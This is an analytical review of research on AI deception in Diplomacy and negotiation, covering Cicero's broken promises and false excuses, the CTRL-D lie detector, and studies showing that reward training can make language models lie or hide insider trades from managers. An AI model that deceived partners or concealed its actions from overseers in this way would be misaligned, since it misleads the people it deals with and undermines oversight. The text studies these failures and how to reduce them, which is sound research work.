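Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people are more deceptive than Cicero. But Cicero sent about 205 messages per game, compared with 107 for each person. Each copy of Cicero broke nearly as many promises per game as each person (1.3 versus 1.4). A fairer comparison would use the share of promises broken, because sending more messages doesn't make a player more honest.

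The counts are also rough. Experts checked 4,792 messages and found 28 broken promises. The program had caught 20 of them and wrongly flagged 19 other messages. In one false alarm, Italy agreed to retreat to Budapest if it lost Serbia, and the program read this as a promise to move to Serbia.

The same study found little overlap between lies and broken promises. In a sample of 1,611 messages sent by people, the senders marked 75 as lies and experts judged 16 deceptive, but only three were in both groups. In one case, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear and labeled the message as true, then moved there anyway. Many of the lies the experts missed were probably about alliances, which needn't show up in any specific order a player gives.

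Cicero's 0.8% therefore doesn't measure how often it lied. The researchers logged Cicero's intents but used them to measure persuasion. No one seems to have published how many of its broken promises contradicted its plan when it made them.

### Persuasion and playing strength

The provisional orders made it possible to measure persuasion. A suggestion counted as successful if the recipient had not planned the move before the negotiation but then ordered it. People's suggestions to each other succeeded 21.1% of the time, while Cicero's suggestions to people succeeded 10.9% of the time. Cicero accepted only 8.6% of people's suggestions. The setup may explain part of Cicero's disadvantage, because these players knew to look for a bot, unlike those in the original league, and usually identified it by the end.

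Cicero nevertheless won 20 of the 24 games. It filled 99 of the 168 seats, so if all players had been equally good, it would have won about 14 games on average, and 20 or more about 1% of the time. Cicero was probably better than these opponents. Wongkamjan and colleagues take the result as a strong sign of superhuman strategy, but it doesn't show that Cicero was better than the best people.

To test whether Cicero's messages contributed to its strength, the researchers had it play 180 games against itself. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages. Depending on the game, they sent their normal messages, only those about game actions, or random messages from old human games. Copies that sent only messages about game actions did best, gaining 0.2 centers over those that sent random messages, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. By comparison, playing France instead of Russia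 gained 2.8 centers.

This is good evidence that Cicero gains little by talking to copies of itself. But a copy of Cicero is harder to persuade than a person, so the result is weaker evidence about games with people. The researchers planned to repeat the experiment with human opponents.

In *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), a USC Viterbi article about the study, co-author Jonathan May goes further and says of Cicero's talk, "It's not reflective of what it's actually doing." His remark is hard to reconcile with the few broken promises the program found, and it fits Cicero's small talk better than its promises about orders.

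### The charge of premeditated deception

In *AI Deception*, the best-known criticism of Cicero's honesty, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) call Cicero "an expert liar". They found several examples of it lying in the published game transcripts.

In Park and colleagues' main example, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero planned the attack with Germany before it promised to help England.

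This is better evidence than a broken promise alone, because the messages to Germany give an indirect, partial record of the plan. But Cicero recalculated its plan after every message, so what it told Germany may no longer have been its plan when it wrote to England. Its planner also chose orders for only one turn at a time and could not represent a scheme to win England's trust now and exploit it later.

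The message writer could have produced the deception without such a scheme. Its input included Cicero's conversations with all the other players, and it was trained on messages from people, who often hide hostile plans behind friendly messages. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the intents worked less reliably when the planned action was hostile. If the promise concerned a later turn, the planner didn't control it at all. So Cicero may have imitated a human trick rather than planned one, though England would have been deceived either way.

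Park and colleagues also report that Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarized zone and soon afterward proposed to Germany that they attack England. A planner that keeps revising its plan can easily do this without having lied. In another of their examples, Cicero was offline for ten minutes because of a technical fault and then said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend, a false statement that a change of plan can't explain.

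Part of the dispute is about definitions. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than truth, whatever the system intends. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) also uses a definition based on effects and classifies Cicero as deceptive despite its designers' aims. Cicero's designers use "honest" to mean that its messages matched its plans when it sent them. The same broken promise can therefore be deceptive under one definition and honest under the other. But the claim that Cicero never intended to help England is about its plan, and the transcripts don't show whether that claim is true.

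The training data for Cicero's message writer included lies, but both critical papers write as if the designers had trained Cicero only on truthful data.

### Silence and excuses

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes an account of a subtler kind of deception from Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero. When Cicero planned to attack a player, its language model wrote messages that were honest about the plan, and a filter rejected them because sending them would hurt Cicero's position. Cicero therefore stopped writing to that player, which hid the attack without any false messages.

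The filter described by Brown and colleagues compared eight candidate messages and removed the worst three when their expected values differed enough. That always left at least five, so this filter can't produce complete silence by itself. Other filters or the program that decided when to write must have contributed, or the filter in use was stricter than the one described. Still, the filter was meant to keep Cicero from revealing damaging information, so the omissions were partly a result of the design.

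On the next turn, Cicero often apologized and said it would have changed its orders if it had seen the other player's message in time. Zijlstra suspects it learned this from people, who often say such things after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well if Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same player. It was also false, because Cicero had taken the message into account and chosen not to answer.

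A false excuse is a stronger objection to the designers' claim than most broken promises are. A change of mind explains why Cicero might attack someone it had promised to help, but not why it would give a false reason afterward. The evidence supports the narrower claim that Cicero was mostly honest about its orders for the current turn. Zijlstra gives no count of the excuses, so we don't know how common they were.

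Deception doesn't require messages. In a no-press game, Zijlstra played Austria and the program Diplodocus played neighboring Italy. Diplodocus repeatedly ordered its units to support his, although they didn't need the help. He took this as an offer of alliance and left himself somewhat exposed, and Diplodocus attacked at once.

### Spotting offers that are too good to be true

A player who receives an offer can't see the sender's plan but can work out what would happen if the offer were false. In a 2025 study, Wongkamjan and colleagues used this idea to build CTRL-D, a lie detector that estimates the players' scores with Cicero's value network.

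Suppose England again offers to support France into Burgundy. If France doesn't accept, it will move its army from Paris to Picardy, which would also block an English move there. The expected scores might be:

| France's order | England's order | France's score | England's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks Burgundy | Supports the attack | 22% | 16% |
| Attacks Burgundy | Moves to Picardy | 12% | 20% |
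| Moves to Picardy | Supports the attack | 17% | 14% |
| Moves to Picardy | Moves to Picardy | 16% | 15% |

CTRL-D calculates three differences:

- **Bait** is what France gains by accepting if England is honest: 22 − 17 = 5 points.
- **Switch** is what France loses if it accepts and England betrays it: 22 − 12 = 10 points.
- **Edge** is what England gains if France falls for the offer: 20 − 15 = 5 points.

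These three values measure England's opportunity and motive to deceive France, but an honest England could make the same offer. CTRL-D therefore also uses the message's wording. A small neural network combines the values with a numerical representation of the text and estimates whether the message is a lie.

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 messages from the 12 human games, 80 of which were lies. *Precision* is the share of flagged messages that are lies, and *recall* is the share of lies the detector flags.

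| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| CTRL-D with promises extracted by people | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| Earlier neural network by Peskov and colleagues | 26.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, asked whether the message is deceptive | 9.5% | 55.1% |

CTRL-D flagged only 20 messages and was right about 19, so its true precision could be as low as 75%. The sample also contained more lies than usual, 8% instead of 4.9%. If 4.9% of the messages had been lies, the same error rates would give a precision of about 92%. Llama flagged almost half of all messages, and its precision was little better than the 8% expected from flagging at random. But it is a small model from 2024, so this result is only weak evidence of what current language models could do.

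CTRL-D missed 61 lies. In 41 of them, none of which were about moves, the software found no proposed orders to evaluate. For example, when a player falsely declares friendship, the value network has nothing to compare. The detector's one false alarm was a promise to Russia that Germany kept, although it could have gained by breaking it.

The researchers then tried CTRL-D on Meta's collection of 40,000 games. It flagged 1.4% of the messages it examined, and human reviewers confirmed 72.7% of these as deceptive. But those games had no labels from the senders, so the reviewers compared each proposal with the sender's final orders. This test therefore measured how well CTRL-D predicts broken promises, rather than how well it detects lies, as the first test had. If CTRL-D flagged an honest offer from a player who later changed their mind, the flag would count as correct in the second test but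 as a false alarm in the first.

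## Does rewarding a model for winning make it less honest?

Unlike Cicero, a language model that learns only from game results has no planner whose intents keep its messages in line with its orders. The argument that such training makes it less honest has four premises:

1. The reward depends on the result of the game, whether or not the messages were true.
2. Messages are free, and no rule binds a player to them.
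3. Some opponents believe false messages and act on them in ways that help the sender.
4. The model already sends some false messages before training, so training has something to reinforce.

If all four hold, training should make false messages more likely wherever they pay. Suppose GRPO compares three copies of a position in which the model plays France:

| France's message to England | France's order | Final score | Advantage |
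|---|---|---|---|
| Promises to stay out of the English Channel | Stays out | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Promises to stay out of the English Channel | Moves in | 0.20 | +0.04 |
| Announces the move | Moves in | 0.12 | −0.04 |

Training reinforces everything France wrote in the second copy, both the promise and the move. The reward is the same whether France lied or made a sincere promise and then changed its mind.

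But the scores depend on what England does next. If England spends the rest of the game fighting France, the second score might fall to 0.10. The advantages would then be +0.033, −0.027 and −0.007, and the same reward would train France to keep its promise.

### Do the premises hold?

The first two premises hold for the published training runs. Good Start Labs also rewarded messages, but true and false ones got the same reward.

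*GameTalk* (Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) provides good evidence that a model can learn to steer an opponent by talking. The researchers used GRPO to train a model that talked with a fixed opponent before a game of rock-paper-scissors. The rules barred the trained model from playing paper, so an opponent that always played rock would never have lost. The model won 17% of games before training and 42% after training on results alone. With an extra reward for making the opponent's choices easier to exploit, it won 56%. The researchers didn't measure how many of these wins relied on false statements.

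Untrained models also send many false messages. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in a sustainability game announced their next moves, and 44% of the announcements were false even though the agents had no permission to lie. In some of these cases, the agents may have changed their minds.

So the argument depends mostly on whether false messages still pay once other players find out.

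### Partners who remember and punish

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied this in Diplomacy itself, using programs that didn't use language. Pairs of programs agreed on formal contracts for the next turn, either to leave each other alone or to give their units specific orders. A program that broke its contracts whenever a simulation of the next turn showed a gain won two to three times as often as opponents that always kept theirs.

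The researchers then let the other players respond. Some refused all further contracts with a program that had broken one with them. Others punished it for the rest of the game by choosing actions with a high value of

V_own − V_breaker

where V_own is the punisher's estimated chance of winning and V_breaker is the contract-breaker's. When most players punished in this way, the contract-breakers won less often than the punishers.

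Finally, the researchers optimized a contract-breaker to win against six punishers. It broke its first contract only when the immediate gain was above one threshold and the others' ability to retaliate was below another, and the researchers tuned both. The best version kept 99.7–99.8% of its contracts. It won 53% of the few games where it broke one, and with peace contracts the first break came at about turn 82 of 101 on average. Overall, it won only 1.0–1.7% more often than the punishers.

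Optimizing for wins can therefore produce a very reliable player without any reward for honesty. But this player is reliable only because the others punish breaches, and it would presumably break more contracts if they didn't. The formal contracts also made every breach obvious, whereas promises in ordinary language can be vague. And punishing puts the punisher at a disadvantage, so players that keep learning may stop doing it. Kramár and colleagues found that their population of punishers was only close to an equilibrium.

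Memory alone isn't enough to keep models honest either. In *When Agents Lie*, five copies of an untrained model played ten rounds of a game, saw every announcement and action, and rated each other's trustworthiness after each round. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill evenly, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke all its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second and 12–28% in later rounds. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 broke 90–100% of them throughout. Its copies hardly trusted each other from the start, so they had little trust to lose by lying.

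### How a training run removes the punishment

The Good Start Labs run had three features that weaken punishment:

- **Frozen opponents.** The other players could retaliate within a game, but they didn't learn from one game to the next. A lie that fooled them at the start of training would still fool them at the end.
- **Short games.** Each game had at most seven movement turns.
- **No memory between games.** A player who betrayed everyone started the next game with a clean record.

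How long a player benefits from keeping its word depends heavily on the length of the game. Suppose France can gain 4 points immediately by betraying England, but this ends a partnership worth 1 point per turn. Betrayal is then worthwhile only in the last four turns. France does better to keep its word for the first 16 movement turns of a 20-turn game, but only for the first three of a seven-turn game. England may also expect the betrayal and stop trusting France earlier, which gives France less reason to be reliable.

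In self-play, the opponents also learn, so they could become more suspicious as the model becomes less honest. The closest experiment, which was on bargaining, didn't show this.

### Used-car salesbots

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap. The buyer has a maximum acceptable price and the seller has a minimum. In each round, both send a message and an offer at the same time. If the buyer offers at least what the seller asks, they trade at the midpoint of their offers. The reward is the trained agent's share of the gap between the two limits, or zero if there is no deal. For example, if the seller's limit is $1.20 and the buyer's is $2.20, a price of $1.90 gives the seller 0.7 and the buyer 0.3.

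The researchers trained only the buyer, only the seller, or one model that played both roles against itself. They used GRPO and a variant called CISPO, which limits the size of updates differently. GPT-5.2 then read each conversation, knowing both limits, and rated honesty from 0 to 4:

- 0 for outright lies about one's own limit
- 1 for misleading claims
- 2 for withholding information without misleading
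- 3 for being fairly open
- 4 for helping the other side even against one's own interest

The table shows the changes from the untrained model when the trained agent knew both limits and its partner knew only its own. It gives the price change as a fraction of the gap.

| Trained role | Method | Change in price | Change in honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
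| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

A drop of 0.35 equals a fall of one level in about a third of conversations. The CISPO seller bargained so hard that the untrained buyers paid slightly more than their limit on average, and so lost money.

This is the most direct evidence that rewarding results reduces honesty, since deception was not part of the reward. But the ratings may partly reflect tougher offers rather than more false statements. In a published negotiation over salt, the seller's limit was $4.52 and the buyer's was $6.17. The untrained seller promised "a fair price" and asked for $5.50. The self-play model used almost the same words and asked for $7.00. The judge rated the first seller 2 and the second 0, although neither opening message included the seller's limit. The second seller may have lied in the next round, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues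 note that the language stayed bland while the offers became extreme.

The ratings of the *untrained* partners also changed, by up to 0.2 in either direction. An untrained agent can behave differently with a new partner, but these shifts suggest that small rating changes aren't good evidence of what training did.

In self-play, the same model played both buyer and seller, and prices mostly shifted in the seller's favor. When neither side knew the other's limit, the seller's honesty fell by 0.24 with GRPO and 0.43 with CISPO. The buyer's credulity rating rose by about 0.15.

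Total welfare (both players' combined gains) also fell. According to the main text, self-play lost up to 0.14 of the gap, but in the appendix that figure is for a trained seller with an untrained buyer, and the self-play figure is 0.08. The two players' shares add up to 1 whenever there is a deal, so the loss comes entirely from failed deals. In one self-play condition, total welfare fell from 0.900 to 0.831, so the share of negotiations that ended without a trade rose by about 7 percentage points. Excessive demands caused these failures, and lies may have had little to do with them.

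Rewarding results doesn't always make a bargainer tougher. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on example negotiations, which about doubled the models' share of the gains from trade but led to fewer deals. Training with GRPO against a fixed opponent then restored the deal rate but lost some of the increase in share. They didn't evaluate honesty, but their results show that what a model learns from a reward also depends on how it behaved before that training.

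### Bids, sales and votes

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied a faster kind of learning. Six models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, competed for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile of its abilities and costs, and GPT-4o played the client, who saw only the bids. After one session, the model reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions, with no change to its weights.

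When the researchers gave no guidance about honesty, the average win rate rose from 6% to 37% after this rewrite, and the share of turns containing a deceptive claim rose from 48% to 63%. The models had already told the client at least one falsehood in 88% of sessions, and this rose to 94%.

Ying and colleagues call deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but a single rewrite can't show what is stable over many generations. The rise in wins also doesn't show that lying caused them. When the researchers steered the rewrite toward honesty, Gemini won every contract, and the share of deceptive turns was only about 40%. But with this steering, Gemini and Kimi-K2 still made 5.3 to 5.4 deceptive claims per session, more than the roughly 3.7 without steering. The researchers interpret this number as rhetorical effort, but they define it as a count of deceptive claims.

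Training on approval has had smaller effects. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for simulated audiences, and fine-tuned them on the versions the audiences preferred. Harmful content increased in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models had instructions to be truthful. One method raised the rate of misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches from 0.91% to 1.43%, a relative increase of 57% but only about five more pitches in a test set of 1,024. Its sales hardly changed. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose more, from 1.7% to as much as 4.8%, while in Llama's it fell from 7.8% to as little as 5.5%.

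*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) found no clear effect on deception from rewarding a model for business results. The untrained model deceived in 51% of conversations when it had an incentive to. Training raised this by at most 8 percentage points, which could be chance. The training was small in scale, so the result doesn't rule out an effect in longer runs.

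Training models for results often makes them less honest, but the size of the effect varies widely, and some measures don't distinguish dishonesty from hard bargaining.

### What is different in Diplomacy?

If France betrays England in Diplomacy, England can support Germany against France for the rest of the game and warn Italy. This gives France a reason to be honest that the bargaining agents lacked, because a cheated buyer can only refuse the deal.

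But having seven players also gives a liar more people to deceive. Promises are private, so Italy can't easily check England's complaint about France. In Kramár and colleagues' experiments, each punishing agent reacted only when a player broke a contract with that agent, so a player could betray each of them once before all of them punished it.

Diplomacy also reveals more than most of these tasks, since orders become public, while a seller never has to reveal its lowest price. Deception seems to increase a lot when some actions are hidden. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026), human raters saw only part of what an agent did, and RL for task success drove the deception rate to nearly 100%. A Diplomacy model that learns from full games against attentive opponents would probably become more careful about promises those opponents can check,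 but it could still lie about other things, such as what Germany told it in private.

A reputation lasts beyond one game only if players can recognize each other, so it can build up in a league with fixed names but not in anonymous games.

A model's honesty also depends on whether the rules allow lying. Diplomacy is well known for allowing it, and a model has read this in its training text even if the prompt doesn't mention it. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, explicit permission to lie raised the share of false announcements from 44% to 65%. Most of the increase came from agents announcing an attack on one target and then attacking another. Giving the agents a memory of their neighbors' behavior hardly changed the overall rate.

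### Is a bluff in a game dishonest?

One objection is that none of this is a problem, because Diplomacy players agree to a game in which others may deceive them, just as poker players accept bluffs. A model that never bluffed would be bad at Diplomacy, and nobody would call a poker program dishonest for bluffing.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* accepts much of this and considers deception a minimal concern when it stays inside a bounded setting and the participants know about it in advance. But it argues that the techniques carry over to fraud and manipulation, because building false trust works in much the same way in a game and outside it. It therefore classifies research by what a deceptive method could do, regardless of the researchers' intent.

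The concern is stronger for a language model than for a poker program, because the same model can also answer customers' questions. Good Start Labs presents Diplomacy training as a way to improve models for other work. Even if the objection is right that bluffing in the game is harmless, the training could still make the model less honest elsewhere.

The answer depends on whether the model learns to deceive only in Diplomacy, where the prompt describes a board and seven powers, or whenever deception helps it reach a goal. Either behavior would earn the same reward in training.

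No one seems to have tested this directly by measuring a model's honesty outside the game before and after Diplomacy training. The indirect evidence is mixed:

- The model that He and colleagues trained on games with hidden roles told fewer outright lies in other conversations, but more partial ones.
- Betley and colleagues, whose work El and Zou cite, found that fine-tuning on narrow, unsafe data can make a model deceptive in unrelated settings. But their data was harmful in itself, and bluffs in a game may not have the same effect.
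- Ying and colleagues took instructions that a model had written after one bidding scenario and used them in nine new ones. With instructions steered toward deception, Qwen won all nine. With instructions steered toward honesty, it won 67%. If that means six of nine, a difference this large would occur by chance about 20% of the time. All the new scenarios also involved bidding, so this says little about other settings.

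So there is reason to worry that the habit spreads, but no evidence yet that it does after Diplomacy training. Running standard honesty tests on the model with and without the Good Start Labs LoRA would check this directly.

### A reward against deception

If rewarding results makes a model less honest, an obvious remedy is to put honesty into the reward. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, did this in a simulated conversation in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. Their measure, *belief misalignment*, tracks the buyer's beliefs about the features of the house:

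misalignment = (distance from the truth after − distance from the truth before) / number of the seller's messages

Suppose the house has no garage, and the buyer thinks there is a 50% chance that it has one. After two messages from the seller, the buyer thinks the chance is 90%. The buyer's distance from the truth has grown from 0.5 to 0.9, an increase of 0.4 over two messages, so the misalignment is 0.2. This measure counts misleading hints as well as false statements. It agreed better with human ratings of deception than four other measures, with a correlation of 0.79.

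The table shows some of the results, with misalignment rescaled to run from 0 to 1. KTO is a training method that learns from examples labeled as good or bad.

| Model | Task reward | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no further training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO for task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
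| PPO against misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

PPO reduced misalignment by 77.6% compared with the instruction-tuned model. Abdulhai and colleagues say it did so without significantly reducing performance, but the task reward fell by about a quarter. Honesty may not have caused the drop, because the model trained by KTO for task reward alone did just as badly. Supervised fine-tuning looks attractive because it reduced misalignment by 40% compared with the untrained model without lowering task reward.

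### Honesty training from general examples

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general honesty training carries over to a situation the training data doesn't cover. In the simulation, an agent or a team of three manages investments under pressure and receives an illegal tip about a merger. The researchers recorded whether the agent or team traded on the tip, hid this in its report, and kept hiding it when a manager asked.

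Their method, PACT, has two stages. First, they fine-tune models on general examples of honest answers, with no insider trading in them. Then a small honest model acts as a teacher for a larger one. The larger model writes its own answers, and at each step training reduces the KL divergence of its word probabilities from the teacher's. The larger model therefore gets corrections in the situations its own answers lead to.

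| Share of runs in which the deception persisted | Before | After fine-tuning | After PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agents | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| Teams | 62% | 30% | 15% |

Losses of accuracy on general tests of mathematics, science and knowledge were small. In 11 of 21 comparisons, accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, and the largest drop was 3.2 points. Onyame and colleagues didn't report how much honesty reduced trading profits, which would be a closer equivalent to losing games of Diplomacy.

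Much of the improvement came from teams that stopped trading on the tip and so had nothing to hide. Fine-tuning reduced the share of teams that traded on it from 68% to 37%, and the share that hid this in their report from 62% to 32%. The teams that did trade on the tip hid it nearly as often as before (about 86% of the time, down from 91%). Reducing concealment this way works well when the hidden act is illegal. In Diplomacy, though, the hidden act is usually an attack, which is legal and often necessary, so a player that became honest by no longer attacking would lose.

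Other remedies also show some promise. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception*, fine-tuning toward honesty reduced deception from 51% to 40%. The training method in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* reduced deception to nearly 0%, but in one task the agents received low ratings for openly admitting their mistakes.

### Could these remedies work in Diplomacy?

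None of these experiments used Diplomacy, and adapting them to it would take some work. A claim that a house has a garage can be checked against the facts, but a promise is a lie only if it contradicts the speaker's plan at the time. Penalizing lies would therefore require a reliable record of that plan, and a penalty based on final orders would also punish honest changes of mind. The model might respond by making only vague promises or none at all.

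Choosing the size of the penalty is another problem. In the example at the beginning, France gains 0.04 by breaking its promise, so any larger penalty would outweigh the gain. But a betrayal that turns a score of 0.40 into an outright win gains 0.60. With a penalty of 0.10, the model would avoid small lies but still tell the decisive one, much like the contract-breaker that waited until late in the game. A penalty large enough to stop every lie might teach the model to avoid negotiating.

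Changing the opponents may be simpler. Kramár and colleagues found that agents kept nearly all their contracts when opponents punished broken ones, without any change to the reward. A training league could include language models instructed to remember broken promises and retaliate, and it could run full-length games so that they have time to do so. This would discourage broken promises that opponents can detect, but not false excuses or lies about other players.
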